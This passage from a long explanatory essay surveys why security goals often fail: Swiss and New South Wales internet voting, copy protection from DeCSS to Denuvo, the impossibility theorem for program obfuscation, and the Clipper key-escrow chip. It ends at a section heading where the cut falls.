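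Swiss Post replied that an attacker would first need control of its servers and help from insiders. That was true, but the proof was meant to protect voters from such an attacker.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* show how quickly the government then retreated. On 12 March the Chancellery announced the flaw and said that it did not affect the older system in use in four cantons (states). Researchers soon found a second flaw that did affect it. On 29 March the Chancellery announced that Swiss Post's system would not be available for the vote in May, and in June the government shelved its plan to make online voting a regular option.

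New Swiss rules took effect in 2022. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-voting* (2022), cantons may use only fully verifiable systems that independent experts have examined. The operator must disclose how its system works and keep paying people who find faults in it. At most 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the national electorate may vote online, not counting citizens abroad and voters with disabilities. Trials resumed in June 2023.

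Swiss Post also invites hackers to attack a copy of the system. Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) reports that none of them broke into the ballot box in July 2026. This is limited reassurance, because a similar test was under way in March 2019 when Lewis and her colleagues found their flaw by reading the code. The duty to publish the code probably protects voters more than the test does.

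The worst failure since the restart came in March 2026, when Basel-Stadt couldn't decrypt 2,048 online votes in a national referendum. No one has shown that hackers were involved. Officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked, a spokesman told Swissinfo for *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The Swiss Federal Chancellery had hired an outside firm to assess whether Basel and three other cantons complied with its rules for online voting.

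The canton's safeguards on the key to the ballot box had locked the canton itself out, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by the security researcher who leads the rankings in Swiss Post's bug-hunting programme, suggests that someone deliberately entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. That is speculation, based mainly on how unlikely it is for three sticks to fail together. The government traced the fault to the canton's use of PIN-protected sticks and found none in Swiss Post's system, according to La Télé's *Lucerne autorisée à tester le vote électronique jusqu'en novembre 2028* (2026).

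The lost votes didn't change any result. A voter living in France complained, and the Basel government agreed that it had violated her political rights. She also wanted the government to rule on its own negligence, but the Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible, as Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports.

Basel's trials are still suspended, but other cantons are expanding theirs. Five cantons offered online voting on 29 November 2026, and the authorities expected about 222,000 people, or 3.95% of the Swiss electorate, to be eligible, according to La Télé's *Feu vert au vote électronique à Neuchâtel jusqu’en 2028* (2026). Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026) reports that Geneva plans to join them in June 2027.

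### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales introduced iVote in 2011, mainly for people who were blind or disabled, lived far from a polling place or were away on election day. Voters cast about 280,000 votes through it in the March 2015 state election.

During that election, J. Alex Halderman and Vanessa Teague found a serious vulnerability, which they describe in *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015). The voting page loaded a visitor-tracking script from another company's server, and that server accepted an obsolete, breakable form of encryption. Someone who controlled the voter's connection, such as the operator of a café's wifi, could replace the script with one that changed the vote before the page encrypted it. The attack would work even if the electoral commission's own servers were secure.

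The commission fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but about 66,000 people had already voted. It called an attack unlikely and noted that 1.7% of online voters had used a telephone line that read their votes back to them, and that none had reported a problem. Halderman and Teague replied that the same malicious script could give voters a false telephone number to call. The last seat in the state's upper house was decided by a few thousand votes.

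In 2019 the shuffling flaw turned up in iVote too, because the same Spanish company, Scytl, had supplied the software. The commission patched the flaw and kept using the system.

An overload finally ended iVote. In December 2021 the state used it in council elections for the first time, and so many people tried to vote with it that some never received the number they needed, according to ITPro's *Supreme Court rules NSW elections void after IT glitch*. In Singleton, 55 of 2,467 iVote ballots failed, according to the Newcastle Herald's *Singleton council election to be declared void following iVote failure* (2022). The NSW Electoral Commission asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on three elections, and in March 2022 a judge declared all three void, "with considerable reluctance". The commissioner apologised in the commission's *Kempsey Shire Council election July 2022* and set up a scheme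 to refund candidates' expenses.

Sadler reports in *Three NSW council election results scrapped due to digital voting issues* that the commission announced the day before the ruling that it would phase out the current version of iVote. At the 2023 state election, blind and partially sighted people could vote by telephone instead.

### No known stolen election

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker changed the result of an election in any of these places. This is evidence that no attacker did so only to the extent that we would have found out.

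We probably would have noticed a crude attack on Estonia. Suppose that 10% of online voters check their votes, that they are a random sample, and that each would report a wrong name. If malware changed 20 votes, the chance that nobody noticed would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it changed 100, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. The lack of complaints is therefore good evidence that nobody has done this on a large scale, but it is no evidence against the attacks that Springall's team and Pereira described, in which the phone shows the voter the right name.

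Estonia is also a much better test than the small American pilots, because it has a motivated enemy. The Princeton signer acknowledges that Estonia has often faced Russian cyberattacks and has a lot of experience resisting them. Twenty years of elections there without a known theft are some evidence that the system is safe, though no number of such elections could prove it.

The failures in Basel and New South Wales came to light because votes were missing, and officials can count missing votes. Altering a vote doesn't change the total number of votes, so the public record of failures will contain many lost votes and few altered ones, whatever the true numbers are.

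Defenders of online voting can fairly ask what voters would lose without it. Postal ballots to and from other countries often arrive late, and Neuchâtel's chancellor says in La Télé's *Vote électronique à Neuchâtel* (2026) that the problem gets worse when two rounds of an election are close together. In Basel's September 2026 vote, which had no online voting, turnout was 22% among citizens abroad and 50% overall, though distance and weaker ties to the canton may explain much of that gap. In Neuchâtel that November, 51% of those who had registered for online voting used it, while overall turnout was 42%, but people who registered were probably more likely to vote anyway. The Swiss system also doesn't fully solve the postal problem. According to Swissinfo, the codes still travel by post and often arrive far too late.

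Postal voting carries risks of theft and pressure at home, which Switzerland accepted long ago. Online voting adds the risk of votes being changed in bulk, and the Swiss caps limit how much that could affect a result. If 2% of the votes in a referendum are cast online and split evenly, an attacker who turned every online No into a Yes would shift the gap between the two sides by two percentage points, which could change only a close result. In Estonia, with 45.6% of votes online, the same attack would shift the gap by more than 45 points.

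## Copy protection for music, films and games

Internet voting is hard to secure partly because a criminal may control the voter's phone. Film studios have a similar problem, except that the attacker may be the customer who owns the device playing the film.

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets a customer play a file but not freely copy it. The seller encrypts the file, which prevents anyone who intercepts it from playing it. But the customer's device needs the key to play the file. In *The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) calls this the Achilles' heel of every such scheme. Putting the key inside locked-down hardware makes it harder to reach, but the customer still has the hardware.

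*Why Unbreakable Codes Don't Make Unbreakable DRM*, a post on Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten's blog Freedom to Tinker, points out that Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that unbreakable codes exist. But a code keeps a message from outsiders, whereas DRM has to keep the film from the person who receives it. The same objection applies to emails that are supposed to delete themselves, an example in Schneier on Security's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*.

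Felten's post describes DRM as fundamentally insecure "at least based on today's state of the art", which leaves room for a future invention. Schneier makes no such allowance, writing that nobody can make digital files uncopyable "any more than water can be made not wet". One reason for such confidence is that a pirate may not need the key, because a camera or microphone can record anything a person can watch or hear. Engineers called this the "analog hole", and Schoen (2003) noted in *the futility of DRM* that entertainment companies were already trying to close it.

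### One copy is enough

Schneier argues that copy protection that defeats 99.9% of hackers is useless, because the one in a thousand who can break it will put the method into a program that anyone can download. A safe that defeats 99.9% of burglars is still a good safe, because a burglar with enough skill to open it will rarely come across it.

A fuller version of the argument came in 2002 from four engineers at Microsoft, a company that sold DRM itself: Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share files, from internet services to discs that friends pass around. They made three assumptions:

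1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy files if they can and if the files interest them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three are true, every popular film will leak, and people who want it can then get a copy from someone who already has one, without breaking the protection themselves. If a million people buy a film and each has a one-in-a-million chance of copying it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With five million buyers it is over 99%. Someone who wants to steal an election usually has to change thousands of votes, but a pirate has to copy a film only once. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) calls this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concludes that copy protection has to be perfect where file sharing is widespread.

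Biddle and colleagues thought imperfect protection would work if people could share only within small, isolated groups. A leaked film would not get far, so even a weak scheme would be highly effective. The design of the DRM might therefore matter less than whether pirates had a searchable index of everything on offer. The courts had recently crippled Napster, a music-sharing service, by targeting its index.

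### DVDs, watermarks and a rootkit

The film industry protected DVDs with the Content Scrambling System (CSS), which gave each maker of DVD players its own key. In 1999 hackers found a key that one software player had failed to hide properly. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people who stayed anonymous released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from a disc. The industry could have made new discs that the stolen key couldn't unlock, but the encryption was so weak that people soon worked out many of the other keys.

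A US court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing DeCSS, while a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen. Neither ruling made much difference to DeCSS's availability, because the code was already all over the internet and, as Biddle and colleagues mention, on T-shirts. They write that DVDs had succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". Film files were still so large that only determined people downloaded them instead of renting a film for a few dollars.

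The record companies hoped to use watermarks, which are marks in a recording that listeners can't hear but a player can detect. A player that found one could block copying or require a licence. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and electronics companies, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could remove the marks from sample songs within about three weeks. Felten's team reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. It gave up the prize money to be free to publish.

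In April 2001, before the team could present its paper, the record industry's trade association, the RIAA, warned it of legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This 1998 US law bans bypassing copy protection or distributing tools for doing so. The team withdrew the paper, but a draft was already online, and the site hosting it reported more than 50,000 visits in 24 hours, according to Schneier's newsletter. The RIAA then said it had never meant to sue, and the team presented its work that August.

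Better watermarks would probably not have saved the plan. Biddle and colleagues point out that every player would need a detector, that most watermarking schemes also put a secret key in each player, and that hackers would eventually extract the key. Customers would also have to buy a player that did less than an ordinary one, which few would do unless the law left them no alternative.

Sony BMG's attempt in 2005 did more damage. Some of its music CDs installed a copy-protection program on any Windows PC that played them. CDs have to work in ordinary players, so Sony BMG couldn't encrypt the music, and only this program prevented copying. Its makers therefore had to stop customers from finding and deleting it, so they used a rootkit, a technique that intruders use to hide their software from a computer's owner. The rootkit hid any file whose name started with a certain prefix, and criminals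 soon hid their own malware by using the same prefix. Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, exposed the program that October. Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another security hole, and the company recalled the discs.

A customer who held down the Shift key while inserting the CD could keep the copy-protection program off the computer and copy the music as usual. The program harmed people who had paid for the disc and did nothing about copies already online.

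Record companies gave up DRM for music downloads soon afterwards, as the experts had advised. In February 2007 Steve Jobs of Apple wrote in an open letter that they had sold fewer than two billion protected songs through online stores the year before, and more than 20 billion unprotected ones on CD. EMI began to sell unprotected downloads that spring, and in January 2009 Apple announced that its store would drop DRM from the songs of all the major labels. The labels also had a commercial motive. Apple's DRM tied its customers' songs to Apple's players, which gave Apple a strong bargaining position, and unprotected files allowed Amazon to compete.

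### Streaming

The critics had also suggested alternatives. Wallach, who had been on Felten's SDMI team, argued in *Copy protection technology is doomed* (2001) that a copyright holder's best protection was an attractive business model, and saw flat-rate subscriptions as a step in the right direction. Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and low cost. Netflix and Spotify later did much of this while keeping DRM.

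DRM can succeed more easily in a subscription service. A subscriber who could save every film might join for a month, fill a hard disk and cancel. To prevent this, the service has to stop only ordinary customers from copying films, and Schneier accepts in his essay that any protection works against people who depend on the software they are given. Studios also insist on DRM when they license their films.

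When someone presses play in a web browser, the streaming service sends an encrypted film. A sealed decryption module, supplied by a company such as Google, then requests the key from the service and unlocks the picture without revealing the key to the browser. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted a common way for websites to use these modules, called Encrypted Media Extensions. On many phones and televisions, the module runs in a protected part of the processor that the device's other software can't read, and services often reserve their sharpest pictures for such devices. If hackers extract the keys from one model, the service can revoke that model by sending it no more keys, or only those for a poorer picture, but a studio can't restrict a DVD this way once it has been sold.

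Pirates still copy protected files. In December 2025 Anna's Archive, a pirate library, said it had copied about 86 million tracks from Spotify, and Spotify confirmed that someone had bypassed its DRM to reach some of its audio. Copies of streamed films and series also continue to appear on pirate sites.

Schneier's technical claim has held up for 25 years. In the same essay, he wrote that the industry was "doomed to fail" in using copy protection to save its existing business, which is harder to judge. Streaming companies have hundreds of millions of paying customers, but nearly all the big ones use DRM, so we can't compare them with similar companies that don't. Subscriptions were on Schneier's list of business models that might work, and people may be paying for the convenience. Schneier did not claim to know how artists would earn a living. Crowley's *Outreach Volunteers Needed* quotes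 a passage in which he compares the question to asking a physicist who has just explained relativity how to reach the stars.

### Games and the first twelve weeks

Games are easier to protect than films. Someone who records everything on the screen has a complete copy of a film but only a video of a game, and to pirate the game they need a working program. Biddle and colleagues thought it more feasible to tie software to one computer than to protect a film or song, because the software maker only has to stop people from tampering with the program and doesn't have to hide a secret in it. They added that hackers had still broken every such system up to that point.

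The best-known copy protection system for PC games is Denuvo, made by an Austrian company of the same name that belongs to the security firm Irdeto. It adds checks to a game that are slow and tedious for a cracker to remove. Cryptographers have proved that no general method can perfectly hide how a program works, but Denuvo's customers only need the checks to last for a while, because a new game makes most of its money soon after release. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) describes how publishers gladly paid for software that seriously delayed pirate copies, even though it annoyed many legitimate customers.

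William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, has estimated how much revenue publishers keep when Denuvo delays a crack. The study covers 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Volckmann compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar uncracked games. A game cracked in its first week loses about 20% of its total revenue, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks and close to zero if it comes after twelve.

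Publishers don't release weekly sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts on Steam, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes. The comparison would also mislead if crackers went first for games that were going to sell unusually well or badly. This is less likely because a game's characteristics did not predict how long its protection lasted, Notebookcheck reports. A more important gap is that every game in the study had Denuvo, so the study couldn't measure how many people refused to buy a game because of it. Volckmann suggests that publishers remove the DRM after twelve weeks, with "minimal losses" and perhaps some extra sales to people who dislike it, according to heise online's *Games*.

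Biddle and colleagues had already written in 2002 that most protection systems aim to "prevent or delay" the first leak. Denuvo fails to prevent copying, as the experts said it would, but a publisher that gets twelve weeks of protection from it has received nearly everything it paid for. The verdict that copy protection can't work was about preventing copying, which is a stronger requirement than the delay publishers were buying.

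### Denuvo in 2026

Even delaying piracy became hard in 2026. At the end of 2025 crackers found a way to bypass Denuvo without removing its checks. They used a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system, to give the checks false information about the computer. This took far less work than removing them. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* reports that some pirate copies appeared within hours of a game's release.

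By the spring, a popular piracy forum was reporting that crackers had beaten Denuvo in every game that used it except virtual-reality titles. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* adds that a pirate version of Capcom's *Pragmata* came out two days before the game did. Irdeto promised stronger versions and said it would not respond by moving its own software underneath the operating system.

A bypass like this may cost publishers less than an ordinary crack. To use it, people have to switch off a Windows protection that blocks unapproved drivers and give a stranger's software deep control of their computer, and some will prefer to buy the game. Volckmann's data end in 2022, before these bypasses existed, so the 20% estimate may not apply to them.

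In September 2026 Denuvo also sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38, who removes the checks in the traditional way, over 26 games including *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Resident Evil Requiem*. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, but Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the DMCA allows anyone harmed by a bypass to sue. Van der Sar believes this is Denuvo's first case against a cracker in a US court. The cracker, who had released cracks for five games in one day that month, responded on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal", according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

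The court let Denuvo demand account details from Reddit, Discord and Valve, which runs Steam. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Reddit refused and that the other two had nothing useful. Someone deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the demands. In late November Denuvo asked for more time to pursue internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange, with leads in several countries. Schneier predicted this difficulty in 2001, arguing that a US law can't reach the whole internet.

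The lawsuit did affect other people. Within two weeks, the group known for the hypervisor bypasses had shut down, and a member cited the legal risk, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). If fewer people are willing to crack games, each game may stay protected for longer, even if the software is no harder to break.

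### Costs to everyone else

Critics of DRM object that it harms people who have no interest in piracy, including security researchers. As a student of Felten's, J. Alex Halderman, who later found the flaw in the iVote system in New South Wales, discovered security holes in Sony BMG's copy-protection software weeks before the scandal broke. He delayed publication to consult lawyers about the DMCA, and customers kept using the discs in the meantime. When the W3C was preparing its standard for encrypted video, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked it to make members promise not to sue researchers under laws like the DMCA. The W3C adopted the standard without the promise, and the foundation resigned from the W3C. US officials now exempt good-faith security research from part of the DMCA, but supporters must win renewal every three years.

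Customers also lose some control over what they have bought. When Microsoft closed its ebook store in 2019, it refunded customers because their books would stop working once it switched off the DRM servers. In 2026 VGC reported that Sony seemed to have added a 30-day DRM check to newly bought digital PlayStation games. Someone who buys a protected game or book depends on the seller to keep such a system running, unlike someone who buys a paper book or an unprotected song.

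DRM can also keep out competitors, as the record companies found when Apple's protection tied their customers to the iPod. It can now keep out new web browsers, which can't play most commercial films without a decryption module that only a few companies make. In 2019 Samuel Maddock, who was developing a small open-source browser, applied to Google to use its module. After four months Google replied that it wouldn't support an open-source product like his. Anyone can change an open-source browser, so customers could control the software that handles the film, and DRM depends on preventing that.

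## Program obfuscation and its impossibility theorem

Denuvo slows crackers by making a game's code hard to follow, a technique called obfuscation. In 2001, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and five colleagues, proved that no method can perfectly hide the workings of every program. This result is a theorem, whereas the verdicts on internet voting and copy protection rest on structural arguments.

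Obfuscation aims to produce a program that anyone can run but whose code reveals nothing to a reader. Suppose Alice discovers a fast way to factor large numbers. She might want to sell Bob a program that uses her method for some narrower task without revealing the method. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had a more ambitious use in mind. If someone could obfuscate a program that encrypts messages with a secret key, the key's owner could publish the program, and anyone could use it to send messages that only the owner could read.

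Barak and colleagues call the ideal a "virtual black box". Whatever people can work out from the scrambled code, they could also have worked out by running the program on inputs of their choice and looking at the outputs. An obfuscator O has to meet three conditions for every program P:

1. O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
2. O(P) is not unreasonably larger or slower than P. (Its size and running time may grow only as a fixed power of the original's.)
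3. For every efficient attacker A who reads the scrambled code, there is an efficient simulator S who never sees any code and does almost equally well:

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(|P|) = 1]| ≤ ε

S^P means that S can run P as often as time allows but is otherwise given only P's length, |P|. The number ε must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/|P| as programs get longer.

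The attacker here only has to answer a yes-or-no question about the program. Barak and colleagues deliberately chose this minimal requirement for a black box because ruling out a weak requirement also rules out every stronger one. A stricter version that let the attacker produce any output would fail at once, because someone who holds the scrambled program can always produce a working copy of it, while someone who can only run it usually can't.

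### The proof

Suppose that an obfuscator meets all three conditions. Choose two random strings of k bits, α and β, and write three short programs:

- The *vault* returns β if its input is α. On any other input it returns a string of zeros.
- The *tester* takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the answer is β. Otherwise it returns 0.
- The *decoy* returns zeros whatever its input.

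An attacker who is given obfuscated versions of the vault and the tester can run the tester on the vault's scrambled code. The result is always 1, because the vault must still return β on input α, however thoroughly it was scrambled. If the attacker receives the decoy instead of the vault, the tester returns 0 unless β happens to be all zeros. The attacker can therefore tell the vault from the decoy almost every time.

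Someone who can only run the programs has no code to give the tester. They can't tell the vault from the decoy unless they guess α. They could submit programs of their own to the tester, but such a program would have to return β on α, so they would again be guessing. If k is 128, a person making a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 million of success. No simulator can match the attacker, which contradicts the third condition.

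The definition concerns one program and this argument uses two, but they are easy to combine into one program that takes an extra bit of input and acts as the vault if that bit is 0 and as the tester if it is 1. The attacker makes two copies, sets the bit to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and runs the second copy on the first. For circuits, which are programs with a fixed input size, the scrambled vault may be too big for the tester's input. Barak and colleagues solved this with a more elaborate tester that lets an attacker check programs larger than that input.

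The proof depends on the fact that people can give code to other programs as data, as well as run it to get answers.

The paper then strengthens the result. It constructs programs for which an attacker can recover the entire original source code from any program that does the same job, although someone with only query access can't learn even one particular bit of it. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or is allowed to make occasional mistakes.

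### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that some programs can't be securely obfuscated by any method, so no obfuscator works for all programs. It may still be possible to obfuscate some useful programs securely. "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" describes its own example as "somewhat contrived". The example is a program designed to recognise its own other half, and few people want to sell a program like that.

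A password check, a more useful program, answers yes to one secret input and no to everything else, which makes it what cryptographers call a point function. In *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions*, Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues built obfuscators for this class, and cryptographers can prove these obfuscators secure from common assumptions. The vault is also nearly a point function, the kind of program that people know how to protect. It becomes impossible to protect only when someone publishes the tester with it.

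Identifying the safe cases is harder than it looks, though. Barak and colleagues show, under widely believed assumptions, that very simple circuits suffice for their counterexample, so the problem isn't limited to complicated programs. They also construct encryption schemes that are secure by the usual standards but reveal their key to anyone who holds a program that encrypts with it. So Diffie and Hellman's idea can't work for every encryption scheme, although it might still work for a well-chosen one.

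The theorem also covers only software. *HOP*, by Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, avoids it by using trusted hardware, much as streaming services rely on a protected part of the processor. The user then has to trust the chip's maker.

### A weaker definition

The 2001 paper also proposed weaker goals that its own proof doesn't rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Take two programs of the same size, C₀ and C₁, that give the same output on every input. An obfuscator meets the definition if no efficient attacker who receives a scrambled version of one of them can tell which it was:

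|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε

The earlier proof has no force here. The vault and the decoy give different outputs on α, so iO makes no promise about them.

This definition also isn't contradictory, because an obfuscator could meet it by searching through all programs up to the size of the original, in a fixed order, and outputting the smallest one that does the same job. Two equivalent programs would then come out identical. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) also credits this observation to the 2001 paper. The search would take impossibly long for any program of interest, so the open question was whether an obfuscator could meet the definition efficiently.

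iO can be useful even though its definition doesn't specify any secret to hide. Suppose a company makes a free trial of its software by disabling the Save button but leaving the code for saving files in the program. It could instead have replaced that code with padding of the same length. The two versions behave identically, so a customer can't tell their obfuscated forms apart. Since the second version contains no code for saving files, nobody can extract that code from the obfuscated first version.

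The same reasoning shows that iO is as good as any obfuscator can be, a result that *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) attributes to Goldwasser and Rothblum. Suppose a better method turns program P into a version P′ that hides some secret. Padding P to the same length and applying iO to both gives results that an attacker can't distinguish. The scrambled P′ can't reveal more than P′ did, so the scrambled P must hide the secret too. But if every version of a program reveals a secret, iO will too. Alice therefore has no guarantee that iO would protect her factoring method.

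Barak and colleagues had wanted obfuscation partly to build public-key encryption and homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on data without decrypting it. Researchers have since shown how to build both with iO by choosing the surrounding scheme carefully. The impossibility theorem still holds, but iO's weaker definition is enough for these purposes.

### Candidates, breaks and a firmer construction

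Twelve years later, in 2013, Garg, Gentry and four colleagues published the first candidate method for achieving iO for all circuits. It was enormously inefficient. In one line of early constructions, the size of the scrambled program grew as the original's size raised to the power 10.92, so doubling the original made the result about 1,900 times larger. Later work cut the power to 5, but doubling the original still made the result 32 times larger. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the 2013 candidate and found it far from practical.

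Its security was also in doubt. Proofs in this field usually show that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem widely believed to be hard. The early iO schemes relied on problems that their designers had invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers kept solving them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, call the process "tortuous" and cite a dozen papers describing attacks.

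Their own construction relies on four older assumptions. Each states that no efficient program can tell a certain kind of structured data from random data:

- *Learning with errors* (2005): the answers to many linear equations in some hidden numbers, with a small error added to every answer.
- *Learning parity with noise*, over large number systems: the same, except that most answers are exact and a few are completely wrong. Its roots go back to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s.
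- *SXDH* (2005): the number g^(xy), for someone who knows g^x and g^y but not x or y, in certain algebraic groups.
- *Simple pseudorandom generators* (2000): the output of a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

Earlier work had shown that three of these assumptions, combined with a special kind of pseudorandom generator, would give iO. Jain and colleagues built that generator from learning parity with noise, using the fact that so few of the answers contain errors. If all four assumptions hold in a suitably strong form, iO exists for all circuits of reasonable size.

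This is much better evidence than the earlier candidates had, because cryptographers had studied these problems for years for other purposes, but it isn't an unconditional proof. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) notes that the construction is not secure against quantum computers, which could solve the SXDH problem. For Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the field's main open question is whether a quantum-safe version exists. Lattices are the usual basis for quantum-safe cryptography, but all the current lattice-based candidates need new assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of them.

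### Still far from use

In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) called the 2020 construction "a pretty amazing theoretical result" but "not even remotely close to being practical". Six years later, it is still far from practical.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, surveyed the field in three posts in the summer of 2026. The first, *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026), estimates that the schemes with the best proofs take more than λ^10 steps to run, where λ measures how hard the scheme is to break and is normally 100 or more. With λ at 100, that is at least 10^20 steps, or about 3,000 years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The second, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026), estimates that the true running time is longer than the lifetime of the universe.

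The main attempt to speed this up is Diamond iO, which a team with members at the Ethereum Foundation is developing. Standard constructions run a slow encryption procedure inside another one for every bit of the input. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replace this with matrix multiplication and estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster. The rest of the computation is now the bottleneck, and their June 2026 revision still describes iO as "far from practical". Diamond iO's security is also less certain because it depends on new lattice assumptions. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, explained how to avoid recent attacks on one of them.

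The team has running code, but according to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A program with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so its owner could instead publish a short table of all 16 answers, which would reveal nothing beyond the program's behaviour. The figures may also understate the time and space needed to obfuscate a whole program securely. In July 2025 Suegami said that the implementation hid only a key inside the program, not the whole program, and that its security settings might be too optimistic.

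A table becomes impractical as inputs get longer. With 64 input bits, it would need about 18 quintillion rows. PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, set 64 bits as a target for the third quarter of 2026 and was marked 10% complete.

Another group of researchers has given up on the usual kind of proof. Their method, local mixing, rewrites a program as a circuit that can run backwards as well as forwards. It then adds junk gates and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for different ones with the same effect, in the hope that nobody can recover the original design. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls this "a wild and risky bet", since many earlier attempts to hide keys in scrambled code have failed. Its supporters reply that today's standard hash functions weren't derived from a famous hard problem either. Cryptographers came to trust those functions after decades of attacking and repairing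 them, and the supporters hope AI can shorten that process to a few years.

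## Government access to encrypted messages

Since the early 1990s, governments have asked technology companies to let police with a warrant read encrypted messages. Engineers use the term "exceptional access" for any design that lets the authorities read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. One form is key escrow, in which a third party holds keys that can decrypt other people's messages. Many of the best-known cryptographers say that nobody can provide exceptional access on a large scale without endangering ordinary users. Their claim has no mathematical proof, unlike the claim that perfect obfuscation is impossible.

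### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, had designed the chip's cipher and kept the details secret. Every chip contained its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Neither half alone revealed anything about the key.

At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit key. The caller's chip then sent a 128-bit access field for the police. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, lists its contents:

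- the chip's 32-bit serial number
- the call key, encrypted with the chip's own key (80 bits)
- a 16-bit checksum, which the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine

The chip encrypted the whole field with another key, which all Clipper chips shared. To listen to a call, the police would record it, decrypt the field with the shared key and read the serial number. The two agencies would then hand over their halves of that chip's key, which would decrypt the call key, which in turn would decrypt the call. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field that passed its test, so a caller couldn't leave the field out.

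Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, realised that the test was weak. The receiving chip didn't have the key inside the caller's chip, so it could verify only the checksum, not whether the field contained the right call key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could try random strings on their own chip until one passed, then send that one. The recipient's chip would decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

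The NSA had given Blaze some prototype cards that put the same system into a computer. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a forged field took on average

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds

or about 42 minutes. That is too long to wait for a phone call to connect, but tolerable for an email or a stored file. Sixty cards working together would take less than 45 seconds.

The short checksum was a fault in one product. With 32 bits, the same search would take a single card about five years, and Blaze found a way to fit 32 bits into the existing field. But two parties who both want to avoid the police have easier methods that a longer checksum doesn't stop. They can encrypt the field before sending it, or leave it out and have the receiving chip generate a valid field and feed it back to itself. Blaze doubted that anyone could design a system that was both generally useful and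 immune to every such trick.

These attacks are evidence that Clipper would have failed as a wiretap. They don't show that it endangered its users, because none of them exposes anyone's messages.

NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had always accepted that users could defeat the access feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble". Blaze had already pointed out that one skilled person could write a software patch and post it on the internet for everyone else. Biddle and colleagues later said much the same about copy protection. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung attacked Clipper and several rival escrow designs. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones.

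### The 1997 report

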